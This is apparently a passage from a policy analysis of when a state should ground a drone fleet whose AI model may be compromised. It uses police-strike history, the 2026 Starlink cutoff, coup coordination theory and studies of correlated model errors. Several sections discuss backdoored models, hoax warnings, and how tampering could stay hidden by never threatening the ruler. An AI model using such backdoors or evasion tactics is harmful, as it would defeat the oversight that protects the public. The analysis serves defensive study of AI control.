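Copenhagen's watch corps began work on 25 October, five weeks after the police disappeared. It started with 70 men and 20 leaders in three shifts, so about 30 people guarded the whole city at any time. It grew to about 700 by the end of November and eventually to about 1,000. Half the men were skilled workers and a fifth were students. They had no police training and no firearms, although a couple of times a week they disarmed a robber with their bare hands. They made beginners' mistakes, such as arresting a bailiff at the request of the man whose property he had come to seize.

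The corps made about 3,300 arrests in half a year, about as many as the police normally made in that time. The comparison makes the corps look more effective than it was, because there was more crime and because the corps had to lock up people whom the police would have let go after taking their names. It had to hold them because it had little chance of finding them again once it released them.

The corps' leaders would not let it investigate, and for a time it would not even arrest an accomplice whose name and address a captured thief had given. So Copenhagen got back some of its patrols within weeks but almost none of its detective work. This matters for the fraction *c*, the part of the machines' work that others can cover. A state may be able to cover half of its drones' patrol work but almost none of their work identifying suspects, and an average of the two would hide how little of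 the latter it can cover.

The judges imposed much longer sentences to try to make up for the missing police, but this had little effect. Trolle concluded that a good chance of being caught deters people more than a heavy sentence they are unlikely to receive.

At least three-quarters of Denmark's trained police were still in the country and could have done the work, but the Germans were hunting them, and their associations thought they should not do police work while their colleagues were in camps. Some Danes called the watchmen strike-breakers. Attitudes began to change after an underground newspaper declared in November that fighting crime was a national duty. Few of Turkey's former pilots came back either, so a minister who expects former officers to step in when her drones are down should first find out whether they would.

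### Separating the missing police from the war

Copenhagen had about 100 robberies in November 1944, which was ten times the monthly average for 1943 and 120 times the average for 1939. The comparison with 1943 is fairer, because robberies had already risen nearly twelvefold between 1939 and 1943, while the police were still at work. But even that comparison mixes the effect of losing the police with whatever else changed in the last winter of the war.

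Much changed during the occupation. Shortages made stolen cloth and tobacco easy to sell. Danes in German service robbed bars and passers-by on raids of their own. A resistance group tried to rob Copenhagen's main railway station to fund its work, and captured thieves regularly claimed, usually falsely, that they had also been stealing for the resistance. The occupation may also have reduced some crime, if opposition to the Germans made people more willing to help each other.

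No similar city kept its police through the same winter, so nobody can separate the effect of losing the police from the effect of the war. The timing of the thefts helps a little, because they jumped within days of 19 September and it is hard to see what besides the loss of the police could have tripled them that week. The rise in robberies over the following three months is more ambiguous, since both the war and the absence of police had more time to affect crime.

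The timing also suggests that the watch corps did not cause the early fall in thefts. Insurance claims had dropped from triple to double the old level by mid-October, more than a week before the corps started. Perhaps people had bought locks and hired guards, or the boldest thieves had taken the easiest goods first. Robberies kept rising as the corps grew, though they might have risen more without it.

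The halting rule becomes stricter if each day of an outage does more harm than the last. The Danish robberies fit that pattern up to the new year, but the thefts were worst at the start. The minister therefore can't count on the first few days doing little harm.

### Police strikes in peacetime

A police strike removes the police from a society that is otherwise working normally, and Andenaes thinks such cases show most clearly how much the risk of detection matters. His example is Liverpool in 1919, where nearly half the police stopped work at midnight on 31 July. According to the official report he quotes, looting began at about 10 pm on 1 August and continued for some days, and looters hit about 400 shops. The strike was so sudden that the authorities had made no preparations and had to call in soldiers, special constables and police from other cities during the looting.

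About 1,100 of Boston's roughly 1,500 police officers went on strike on 9 September 1919. Crowds smashed windows and looted shops that night. The governor sent in several thousand state guardsmen, who restored order within days but stayed until December while the city hired a new force. Eight or nine people died, several of them shot by the guardsmen who had replaced the police.

Montreal's police walked out on the morning of 7 October 1969 and returned to work after about 16 hours. By then robbers had held up at least six banks, looters had broken into about a hundred shops, and two people had been shot dead. Much of the violence grew out of a protest by taxi drivers who were already angry at a company with a monopoly on airport trips. Soldiers and provincial police arrived the same day.

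The strike in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo lasted three weeks, from 4 to 25 February 2017. The military police, who patrol the streets, cannot legally strike, so their relatives blocked the barracks gates. Counts published at the time recorded a little over 200 killings, about three times the usual rate. Killings are a better measure than thefts because people report them even when no police are available to take the report. Federal soldiers began patrolling within days, but killings stayed high through the first week.

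In New York, by contrast, about 20,000 patrol officers refused their normal duties from 14 to 19 January 1971, and the city saw no obvious rise in crime. The strikers said they would still respond to emergencies, detectives and senior officers kept working, and the weather was cold. People remember the Boston and Montreal strikes because they went badly, so a list of famous strikes exaggerates the average harm of a strike.

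All these accounts compare a place with itself at other times, so they cannot show what the same days would have been like with the police at work. A dispute bitter enough to make officers strike may also come when the city is already tense. But the speed of the change in Liverpool and Montreal is hard to explain without the strikes. That speed also means that the three-day repair, which looked short in the earlier comparison, would leave more than enough time for serious looting.

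### A gap that criminals did not notice

A study of patrols in Milan has the comparison group that the strikes lack. The city has two police forces, the Polizia and the Carabinieri, which swap areas when shifts change, about every six hours. The new patrol is supposed to relieve the old one on the street. Police unions complain that about half the time there are too few cars for this, so the old crew has to drive back to headquarters and hand over its car. The drive takes 15 minutes on average. Neighbourhoods far from headquarters may have no patrol for a few minutes.

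Mastrobuoni (2019), in *Police Disruption and Performance*, examined 2,167 robberies of businesses in and around the city. The police cleared a robbery if they arrested at least one robber. They cleared 14.8 per cent of robberies when no shift change was near, but only 9.1 per cent of those within 15 minutes of one. To rule out other causes, such as tired officers or evening darkness, he compared businesses close to headquarters with those further away at the same times of day. The clearance rate fell near shift changes only for the distant businesses. After allowing for other differences, he estimates the fall at about 30 per cent.

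He then looked for signs that robbers took advantage of the dips. Robberies rose around shift changes because many shops were about to close. The increase was no larger far from headquarters, where the patrols were missing. Robbers who struck at these times did not use guns more often or take more money, though one might expect both if the most skilled robbers had chosen the moment.

Mastrobuoni's explanation is that the public doesn't know how the rotation works, and even a robber who did could not predict where a car would be missing. Police strikes are different, he notes, because everyone knows about them. This agrees with Andenaes's point that people respond to the risk they believe they are running. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Sweden banned most private driving at weekends to save petrol, which made anyone in a stolen car conspicuous. Car thefts reportedly fell on those days, although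 most of the thieves were young joyriders, whom few would have expected to consider the risk of being caught.

A gap that nobody notices can still cause crime later. Suppose a robber continues until the police catch him, and each robbery has a chance *p* of leading to his arrest. He will commit 1/*p* robberies on average, or about seven if *p* is 14.8 per cent. If he escapes arrest only because a patrol car was returning to headquarters for a shift change, he can be expected to commit about seven more. The victims would have no reason to connect those robberies with the shift change.

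The Milan gaps lasted minutes and affected a few neighbourhoods while the rest of the police were working, so they are weak evidence about an outage of several days. A weakness that a few people discover by accident can also become public knowledge without any announcement. Andenaes describes thefts from a Norwegian military arsenal. Boys told each other how badly it was guarded, and more and more of them tried to steal from it. The thefts ended only when two boys who had been caught breaking in killed a watchman.

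### Georgia's traffic police and Iraq's army

In the summer of 2004 Georgia's new government dismissed the country's entire traffic police, roughly 15,000 officers, before their replacements were ready. The officers were notorious for stopping drivers to demand bribes. A new patrol force, much smaller and better paid, began work in Tbilisi in August and later spread to other regions. Accounts of how long the roads went without either force range from about one month to three.

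Disorder did not follow. Georgian officials even said that the roads became safer because nobody was pulling cars over for money. They had reason to praise their own reform, and accident figures from a poor country in upheaval would be a weak check on their claim. But there are good reasons why little went wrong. The traffic police had been doing little useful work, so their absence mattered less than one would expect from the size of the force. Drivers have their own reasons to avoid collisions. Other branches of the police still dealt with burglars and murderers, and people could see that a replacement force was coming.

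If a minister's drones are already working for smugglers, grounding them reduces enforcement by less than the size of the fleet implies, because part of their normal work has already stopped. The comparison is limited, though, because a compromised drone may do its job perfectly on all but one day.

On 23 May 2003 the American-led occupation authority in Iraq formally dissolved the armed forces and the defence ministry, putting several hundred thousand men out of work. Paul Bremer, who led the authority, argued that the order changed little because the army had already fallen apart during the invasion. The soldiers had gone home, many with weapons. They protested, and after about a month the authority announced it would pay most of them a stipend. By then a revolt against the occupation had begun, and former officers became important in it.

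In April 2003, looters stripped ministries, museums and hospitals in Baghdad after the old regime's police and soldiers had vanished, and American troops mostly did not intervene. The enforcement gap caused this harm. The order disbanding the Iraqi army, issued weeks later, added a second danger by leaving trained men with weapons, a grievance and no income. Historians disagree about how much of the later violence would have happened without the order.

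A fleet that the state has really switched off cannot produce that second danger, because drones do not need wages, resent dismissal or join revolts. But someone still has to guard the weapons. In Iraq, looters took large quantities of munitions from unguarded depots. A state that grounds 4,000 armed drones needs trustworthy guards at a time when it may have very few. It also needs to be sure that the stop order has reached every drone, since a compromised drone that is still flying is more dangerous than a resentful soldier at home.

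### Why some gaps did more harm than others

| Case | Length | Did the public know? | Who filled in | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 1944–45 | Seven and a half months | Yes | Citizens, then an untrained watch corps | Thefts tripled at first; robberies rose about tenfold by November |
| Liverpool, 1919 | Several days of disorder | Yes | The remaining police, soldiers and outside police | About 400 shops looted |
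| Montreal, 1969 | About 16 hours | Yes | Soldiers and provincial police | About 100 shops looted and at least six banks robbed |
| Espírito Santo, 2017 | Three weeks | Yes | Soldiers, within days | Killings about tripled |
| New York, 1971 | Six days | Yes | Detectives and senior officers | No obvious rise in crime |
| Georgia, 2004 | One to three months | Yes | Other branches of the police | No reported wave of disorder |
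| Milan's shift changes | Minutes | No | Patrols elsewhere in the city | Fewer arrests but no sign of extra robberies |

The length of the gap alone does not explain the differences. Montreal had serious disorder in less than a day, while Georgia had none reported in a month or more. A longer gap gives more people time to learn about it and get organised, as Copenhagen's robbers did. It also gives the state and its citizens time to respond, so the worst day may come early or late depending on which side learns faster.

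Publicity probably matters more in a short gap. Few people in Milan could have known a patrol was missing, whereas everyone in Montreal knew the police had gone. A missing fleet of patrol drones would be more like Montreal, because anyone can see an empty sky. Mastrobuoni notes that criminals in Milan cannot tell a patrol car on duty from one that has finished its shift. The minister might similarly hide the gap by flying some of the drones under remote control or on a simple autopilot that does not use the suspect model. This would work only until someone committed a crime in front of a drone and nothing happened. Software that searches camera footage for wanted people is easier to take down quietly, as long as the staff who use it don't talk.

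The substitutes had to be already present and able to do the particular job. New York's detectives and senior officers were at work when the patrols stopped, while Liverpool had to send for help after looting had begun. Soldiers who can guard a shopping street within hours can't take over a murder inquiry.

The kind of work the police did mattered most in Georgia, where much of what the traffic police did was harmful. In Copenhagen, traffic rules held because bystanders could enforce them, but the coupon rules failed because only an official could detect and fine a false claim. A state that uses its drones mainly to fine speeding drivers can probably ground them for a week without much trouble. Grounding them for even one night may be too long if nothing else would stop a crowd from looting shops or an organised opponent from attacking parliament.

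## Who can exploit an outage, and how that changes a ruler's choice

Anyone who wants to use an outage has to learn of it, prepare, and finish before the fleet returns. If learning takes *N* days, preparing takes *P* days and the act itself takes *W* days, the opponent needs

*N* + *P* + *W* < *G*,

where *G* is again the length of the gap. A thief who notices the empty sky can do all of this within an hour. A foreign general who has to bring three brigades to the border needs a gap of weeks, unless he knew the date in advance and moved them before the drones stopped.

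| Opponent | What they must know | How fast they can act | How long a gap they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary criminals | That nobody will come to a particular street | Within hours | Minutes to hours |
| Coup plotters | When the fleet stopped and which human units might still resist | Within hours if they have prepared, otherwise months | Hours to a few days |
| Foreign army | Where the defence is weak and roughly for how long | Within days if its troops are close, otherwise weeks or months | Days to take ground |
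| Mass protesters | That many other people also know and will come | Days for the first crowds | Usually weeks |

These are rough judgements, and a lucky or well-organised group could do better than they suggest. The opponents also differ in how they fare once the drones return. Thieves keep what they stole. A foreign army has to hold its new ground against the whole fleet. Plotters who have taken the interior ministry may also have the command codes. If so, the repaired fleet will work for them, and they only have to hold out until the engineers finish. Protesters are in the worst position. Crowds have sometimes won because soldiers came to sympathise with them, but a repaired drone will not, so protesters need the ruler to give way before the repair is done.

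### Russia's loss of Starlink

In February 2026 Russian units in Ukraine suddenly lost Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, and Ukraine attacked within days. Russia had no official access. Its forces had imported terminals through intermediaries and opened accounts in the names of people in third countries, according to The Insider's *No connection*.

Russian units used Starlink to send live video from reconnaissance drones to command posts, which let them correct artillery fire and guide attack drones. Commanders also used it to direct small assault groups through areas where the two sides' positions were mixed together. From late 2025, Russian units mounted terminals on drones. *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank that maps the war daily,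 reports that this let a cheap plywood-and-foam drone with a normal range of about 30 kilometres hit vehicles on a highway up to 100 kilometres behind the front.

Ukraine and SpaceX cut off Russian forces' Starlink terminals in stages. By 31 January they had blocked the signal to any terminal moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour, to counter drones. On 2 February Ukraine's defence minister announced a list of approved terminals. Soldiers registered theirs through the army's battlefield software and civilians through public service offices, and SpaceX would disconnect the rest. On 5 February Russian terminals failed along the front. *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*, published by the Polish research institute OSW, cites a Ukrainian defence adviser who said the vast majority of Ukrainian users had registered in time. The outage therefore affected Russian forces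 almost exclusively.

Ukrainian forces attacked in the east of Zaporizhzhia region on 8 and 9 February. Between 11 and 15 February they regained 201 square kilometres, the most in so short a time since June 2023, according to the news agency AFP's analysis of Institute for the Study of War data (BSS, *Ukraine made fastest battlefield gain in 2.5 years last week*, 2026). The institute judged that the counterattacks were likely exploiting the outage. Ukraine had helped to arrange the outage, so it knew about it in advance and could prepare. It is unclear whether Ukraine planned the offensive around the date.

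Russia quickly found substitutes for some tasks. By 9 February it was sending large numbers of terminals for its own satellites to the front, and its drones were relaying signals to one another. But the Institute for the Study of War expected Russia to need at least half a year to resume some of the long-range strikes. Russia began launching a new group of communications satellites in late March, and by August its forces were reportedly using them for precise drone strikes (Institute for the Study of War, 2026).

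### How much the outage helped Ukraine

The figure of 201 square kilometres needs care because it includes 129 that Moscow had only claimed to control. Ukraine's government and military analysts agreed that Russia had controlled the other 72. The Insider mentions a more conservative estimate of 49 square kilometres for the main sectors. OSW's *Ukrainian counterattacks in Zaporizhzhia Oblast. Day 1455 of the war* notes that the fighting took place in areas that Ukraine's General Staff said it already held, though some Ukrainian observers put them in a grey zone that nobody controlled. One Ukrainian soldier told Gwara Media that he laughed at the news because some of the settlements had been free for two months.

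A later American estimate is much higher. Euromaidan Press' *Pentagon* reports that the Pentagon's inspector general, citing military intelligence, said the offensive took about 400 square kilometres after the terminals stopped working. That figure probably covers a longer period than AFP's five days.

Observers also disagree about how badly the outage disrupted Russian command. A Russian deputy defence minister claimed that it had not affected the drone troops, which pro-war bloggers dismissed as public relations. The Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for Feb. 13-16, 2026* (2026) is more credible, since the group is independent and critical of the invasion. It found some possible delay in Russian reactions but no panicked withdrawal, collapse of the lines or significant loss of command. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 clashes on 1 February and never more than 200 a day over the following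 week. This drop is weak evidence of disruption, because 1 February was unusually violent compared with the January and February average of about 180 clashes a day, and the number fell before the widespread failure of 5 February.

In the same weeks, Ukraine also moved large forces to the area, and Russia's government restricted Telegram, the messaging service its soldiers relied on. Russian bloggers complained that messages between units and command posts now took hours instead of minutes (Stuart, *Ukraine reclaims more than 200km of territory*, 2026). Winter had also slowed Russia's advance before any change to Starlink. According to the Ukrainian monitoring project DeepState, Russia took 445 square kilometres in December, 245 in January and 126 in February (cited in Conflict Intelligence Team, *Sitrep for Feb. 23-March 2, 2026*, 2026).

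By that count, Russia made a net gain in the month of the outage. AFP's figure of 123 square kilometres, reported in Adnkronos' *Ukraine, Russia’s advance slows, February marks negative record for progress* (2026), is almost the same. But the Finnish group Black Bird calculates a net Russian loss of 37 square kilometres, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Chart of the week*, which adds that most of Ukraine's advances were clearing operations and did not break through Russian defensive lines. The outage most likely made a local Ukrainian attack easier but did not lead to a breakthrough.

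Russia's army lost communications in the cutoff, but it did not roll back a model. Nobody suspected its soldiers of disloyalty, and they stayed in their trenches with their weapons, radios and field telephones. An army that grounded a fleet of fighting drones would lose the fighters as well as the link between them, so a waiting enemy could probably take more advantage of the outage. But a ministry can often choose when to roll back, while Russia had no control over when the cutoff came.

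Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that on 14 October Ukrainian drones began to lose their satellite links at speeds above 160 kilometres an hour, and several operations failed. The speed limit dropped to between 60 and 80 the next day and rose again the day after. Sources in the Western press blamed the Trump administration, which was in a dispute with Ukraine's president. A supplier that can cause an outage can exploit it without troops by offering to end it in exchange for concessions. A state that buys its fleet's model abroad should therefore count the seller among the opponents who could exploit an outage.

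### Why public news of an outage matters

Criminals can act alone, but protesters and most coup plotters need other people to join them, and those people will want to know who else is taking part. Public news of an outage helps them coordinate because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too.

Timur Kuran's *Now Out of Never* (1991), an article on the East European revolutions of 1989, describes people who hide their real opinion of the government. Each person has a threshold, which is the share of the population that must already be protesting before he or she will join. In an example adapted from Kuran's, ten people have thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The first person protests alone, because one protester is only 10 per cent of the group and the next-lowest threshold is 20 per cent.

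Now suppose the government grounds its police drones, and the lower risk reduces every threshold above zero by ten percentage points. Two people join the first, bringing the share in the street to 30 per cent. That is enough for two more to join, and so on until all ten are in the street. If the outage had lowered the thresholds by only five points, no one would have joined the first person.

People hide these thresholds, so neither the minister nor the opposition can tell in advance whether an outage will start a revolution or pass quietly. Kuran uses the same reasoning to explain why the events of 1989 surprised even the people who took part. In Leipzig, about 70,000 people marched on 9 October and the security forces did not fire. Two weeks later, more than 200,000 marched. A grounded fleet would also show people that they could march safely, but only for a while. Protesters would know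 that the drones would come back, possibly with orders to find them, so an outage should lower thresholds less than a mutiny would.

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) describes a similar problem inside armies, drawing on interviews with participants in coup attempts in Ghana and data on coups worldwide. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game in which most officers want to end up on the winning side and avoid shooting at colleagues, so each does what he expects the others to do. Plotters rush to the radio station to convince every officer that the others believe the coup has already succeeded. If they can do that, the coup usually succeeds.

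A drone that works as intended does not switch sides to join the likely winner, so while a loyal fleet is flying, plotters who have won over every human officer still have to face the drones. When the fleet is down, the human officers decide the outcome, and they are back in Singh's game, where each tries to join the side that the others will join. A public announcement of the outage tells all of them at the same moment that the drones cannot defend the government. Governments can also use broadcasts to influence which side officers expect to win. During the Turkish coup attempt of 2016, President Erdoğan appeared on a news channel by video call and asked people to go into the streets, which showed wavering officers that he was free and that the plotters did not control the airwaves.

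A secret outage may help nobody, just as the robbers in Milan gained nothing from patrol gaps they didn't know about. Even if an outage is public, three hours is too short for a crowd to grow or for a distant brigade to arrive. But secrecy doesn't protect a ruler against plotters who caused the outage themselves. It also leaves shopkeepers exposed, because they won't hire guards if they believe the drones are working.

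### Why a ruler may keep a suspect fleet flying

The halting rule compares harms to the public, but a ruler may care more about staying in office. Let *h* be the chance per day that someone overthrows him while the fleet is down, and *k* the chance per day that a compromised fleet helps to overthrow him while it is flying. If he thinks only of his own survival and the daily chances are small, he halts the fleet when

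*q* > *h*/*k*,

where *q* is again the probability that the fleet is compromised. Say *k* is 10 per cent. A popular leader whose *h* is 0.1 per cent should halt once the probability passes 1 per cent. A hated one whose *h* is 2 per cent will wait until it passes 20 per cent. At any suspicion between those figures, the popular leader grounds the drones and the hated one lets them fly.

The ruler's caution then harms the public. If the fault makes drones ignore smugglers or shoot the wrong people, but gives nobody a way to remove him, *k* is close to zero and he has no selfish reason to halt the fleet. A foreign intelligence service that understood this could keep control of the fleet for longer by making sure its tampering never threatened him personally.

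Fear of a gap can also make a ruler avoid auditing the fleet. An audit might leak, and news that the government doubts its own drones could encourage plotters almost as much as an outage. Engineers will also report fewer problems if they see that the last person who reported one lost his job. The ruler's estimate of *q* then stays low because nobody is measuring it. This is a prediction based on incentives, and the Pentagon's slow removal of Claude is at most weak evidence for it.

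### Outages caused by a false alarm

A minister who readily grounds the fleet has the opposite problem. An enemy who can't compromise the model may still be able to cause an outage by persuading her that someone has.

The persuasion may not need to be very strong. In the earlier example, where a compromise could let plotters take control of the drones, she should ground the fleet if the probability of a compromise is above 2 per cent. Suppose she puts it at 0.5 per cent, then receives a warning from a source that seems good. If such a warning has a 40 per cent chance of appearing when the fleet is compromised and a 5 per cent chance when it is sound, it is eight times as likely to appear when the fleet is compromised. Her estimate rises to about 3.9 per cent, so she grounds the fleet, although the odds are still about 25 to 1 that it is sound.

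Once the ruler knows that enemies send false warnings, she will give warnings less weight. If hoaxes raise the chance of a warning to 20 per cent for a sound fleet and about 50 per cent for a compromised one, the same warning raises her estimate of the chance that the fleet is compromised only to about 1.2 per cent, and she keeps the drones flying. But she will also ignore an honest engineer who has found a real backdoor. An enemy can therefore gain from hoaxes whether or not she believes them, since her disbelief helps to hide a later compromise.

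A hoax gains its sender little unless someone is ready to use the gap, and a good investigation may expose him. The minister can also make a hoax less useful by demanding evidence her engineers can check, such as a changed fingerprint, before she acts. This works less well when the alleged compromise happened in training. If a warning arrives while foreign troops are massing at the border, she should be more suspicious of a hoax and also expect an outage to do more harm. But an enemy with a real backdoor might choose the same week to use it.

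### Danger or last restraint

Most governments would see the gap only as a danger. An outage exposes the public to crime and an elected parliament to a military coup. The people best placed to exploit it are already armed and organised, and they may have caused it. A lawful government that cannot protect its courts for three weeks may be overthrown before the drones are back in service.

The opposite judgement is that a perfectly reliable fleet would be more frightening than one that sometimes fails, at least in the hands of a tyrant. The worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* is that rulers with automated forces will no longer need anyone's consent. But if a fleet may have to stop, its owner still has to consider who would defend him while it is down. He has a reason to keep some soldiers content and to avoid making everyone else hate him, because both lower *h*. He also needs engineers to repair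 the fleet, and if they refuse, they have some of the power that officers once had when they refused to shoot.

This restraint is real but weak. A ruler who expects one outage in twenty years has little reason to govern more gently in the other nineteen, and he can arrest his opponents before a planned halt. If AI systems come to do the repairs, the engineers lose their leverage. The gap also favours small groups of plotters over protesters, who have the best claim to speak for the population. Protesters need the longest outage, while plotters need only hours and may inherit the fleet, so one tyrant could replace another. A hated ruler who fears the gap may also keep compromised machines in service, which would harm the people the gap was supposed to protect.

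A state that wants to limit its rulers could design outages that do this better than accidental ones. For example, the drones could require a permission that expires every month unless the legislature renews it. Elected representatives could then choose when an outage happens and prepare the human police first. This arrangement would fail if the ruler could rewrite the software or intimidate the legislature, so it would do more to preserve a democracy than to help people living under an established dictator. Accidental outages may be the only kind available to those people, and any technique that shortens outages for an elected government would also shorten them for the dictator.

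## Model diversity as a safeguard

A state can also make outages smaller through model diversity, which means running different parts of its fleet on models that developers built separately. If the minister divides the 4,000 drones over her capital into four equal groups, each with its own model, she can ground one group if its model is suspect and keep the other 3,000 drones flying. The shortfall is then 25 per cent instead of 100. It drops to 17.5 per cent if each remaining drone can fly 10 per cent more than usual, and disappears if each can fly a third more.

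When one model is grounded, the groups running the other models have to be able to do its work. If only one model can fly at night, grounding it leaves the city with no night patrols, regardless of the average shortfall. The minister would do better to mix all four models in every district and on every shift, so that losing one reduces patrols everywhere but leaves no street unpatrolled. Mixing them also means that no model guards the parliament alone.

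### The odds with one model and with four

Suppose a fleet runs four models, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being compromised over the next year. The chance that at least one is compromised is 18.5 per cent (1 − 0.95⁴), and the chance that all four are is 1 in 160,000 (0.05⁴). A fleet with a single model has a 5 per cent chance of losing everything. Moving to four models therefore makes some failure nearly four times as likely but total failure 8,000 times less likely.

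The expected share of the fleet affected is 5 per cent whether the fleet runs one model or four. Diversity helps only if a total outage does more than four times the harm of an outage that removes a quarter of the fleet. If harm rises with the square of the shortfall, as in an earlier example, four models reduce the expected harm by about 71 per cent, but if harm is proportional to the shortfall, they don't reduce it. Where a small gap is almost as bad as a large one, as with the border radar stations, four models cause more expected harm than one because gaps occur more often.

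The minister can also act on weaker suspicions. When harm rises as the square of the shortfall, a day without a quarter of the fleet does harm of *a*/16. A day of service by a compromised quarter does harm of *b*/4 if that harm is proportional to the group's size. She should then halt the group when *q* > *a*/(4*b*). If the suspicion is that plotters might take control of the drones, this lowers her threshold from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

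The greater chance that some model fails is still a drawback. A plotter who needs only a few hundred drones to seize the parliament will attack whichever of the four developers has the worst security, so adding a careless fourth supplier could leave the state less safe. But he would then face 3,000 drones that he doesn't control, whereas in a homogeneous fleet he would control them all.

### Failures with a common cause

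The figure of 1 in 160,000 holds only if the failures are independent. Reliability engineers have long worried about common cause failures, which can cancel the benefit of having spares. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, defines these as several failures arising from one shared cause. The nuclear industry led the work on this problem, and nuclear and railway engineers commonly use the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction *β* of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the components together, and that the rest affect only that component.

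With *p* = 5 per cent and *β* = 30 per cent, each model has a 1.5 per cent chance of failing from the common cause and about a 3.5 per cent chance of failing alone. The chance that all four fail is

*βp* + (1 − *βp*)[(1 − *β*)*p*]⁴ ≈ 0.015 + 0.0000015,

or about 1.5 per cent. This is 2,400 times the figure for independent models. The first term doesn't depend on the number of models, so a fleet with ten of them would still have a 1.5 per cent chance of total failure.

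| Share of failures with a common cause | At least one of four models compromised | All four compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.5% | 0.000625% |
| 10% | 17.2% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 14.6% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 11.9% | 2.5% |
| 100% (equivalent to one model) | 5% | 5% |

The beta-factor model is crude. *Common Cause Failure Models*, PTC's guide to reliability software, explains that the model ignores every case between the failure of one component and the failure of the whole group. It therefore has no term for half the fleet failing together, which would happen if two of the four developers bought data from the same poisoned source.

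Common causes also affect what the minister should do when her engineers find one compromised model. If *β* is 30 per cent, there is about a 30 per cent chance that the same cause has reached the other three. She was ready to ground a whole fleet at 2 per cent, so she should ground the remaining 3,000 drones, at least until the engineers trace the fault to something that only the first model had. The benefit of diversity therefore depends on how quickly they can rule out a common cause. This could take an hour if a fingerprint shows that someone altered one developer's file after training, but tracing a poisoned data set of unknown origin might take weeks.

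The 30 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured *β* for compromises of AI models, and estimates of it can easily be too optimistic. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies a similar formula to eleven AI agents that each err 5 per cent of the time, and treats a correlation of up to about 0.99 between their errors as tolerable. At that correlation, the paper's own formula gives the group an error rate of up to 4.95 per cent, barely lower than a single agent's.

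Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when the required failure rates are extremely low. By the rule of thumb used earlier for testing patrols, a state would need about 480,000 years without a total failure to be confident that the yearly chance of one is below 1 in 160,000.

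### Programs that fail together

Engineers can, however, test independence where failures are more frequent, as they have with N-version programming. In this method, several teams write a program to the same specification and the system acts on the majority's output. In the classic test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities each to write a program that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

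Six of the programs never failed, and the others each passed more than 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, and in two of those tests eight failed at once. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 tests with multiple failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

About half the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared faults occurred at both universities. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people into the same mistakes. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

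Knight and Leveson concluded that using multiple versions may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, but not that it is useless. The programs they tested were short, at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. But according to a follow-up by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), slightly different working conditions would probably not have helped much. A minister who asks four developers to use different offices and tools therefore shouldn't expect their models to fail independently.

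Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected from independent failures. This ratio of 3.7, compared with about ten for the students, doesn't show that the agents were more independent, because one very poor program, which failed 10,469 tests, accounts for most of the expected 115. Among programs in the same language, joint failures were between 17 and 155 times as common as expected. Many of the agents drew a circle through three points where the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

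Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every possible trio of programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. The worst trio failed 419 tests, far fewer than the worst program. Voting could correct a mistake made by one program in a trio, but not one shared by two.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a broader range, with twelve models and 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved only 43 or 44 per cent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 per cent when one model had written all of them. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. If drones behave similarly, a second model will be least useful in unusual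 situations, when the minister most wants a second opinion.

A second model can still help detect a compromise. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals and turned them red if they disagreed. A ministry could similarly run two models on the same camera footage. If a backdoor made one model ignore a van with a certain pattern on its roof and the other reported the van, the disagreement would expose the fault even if nobody knew the trigger. Engineers would need a third model, or a person, to decide which model was wrong. There would be no disagreement if both models had the same backdoor.

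### AI models that make the same mistakes

The programs in those experiments were ordinary software. An AI model that recognises trucks or interprets orders may itself fail, so comparisons of models' own answers are closer to the minister's problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second. Random choice would have given 13 and 33 per cent respectively. In a third test, 20 models also made similar errors when rating job applicants' résumés.

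Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more on their errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after controlling for those factors. Diversity is therefore likely to be a weaker safeguard for a state that buys the four best models on the market.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two excellent models agree often simply because both are usually right. The measure is

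*κ* = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ)/(1 − *c*ₑ),

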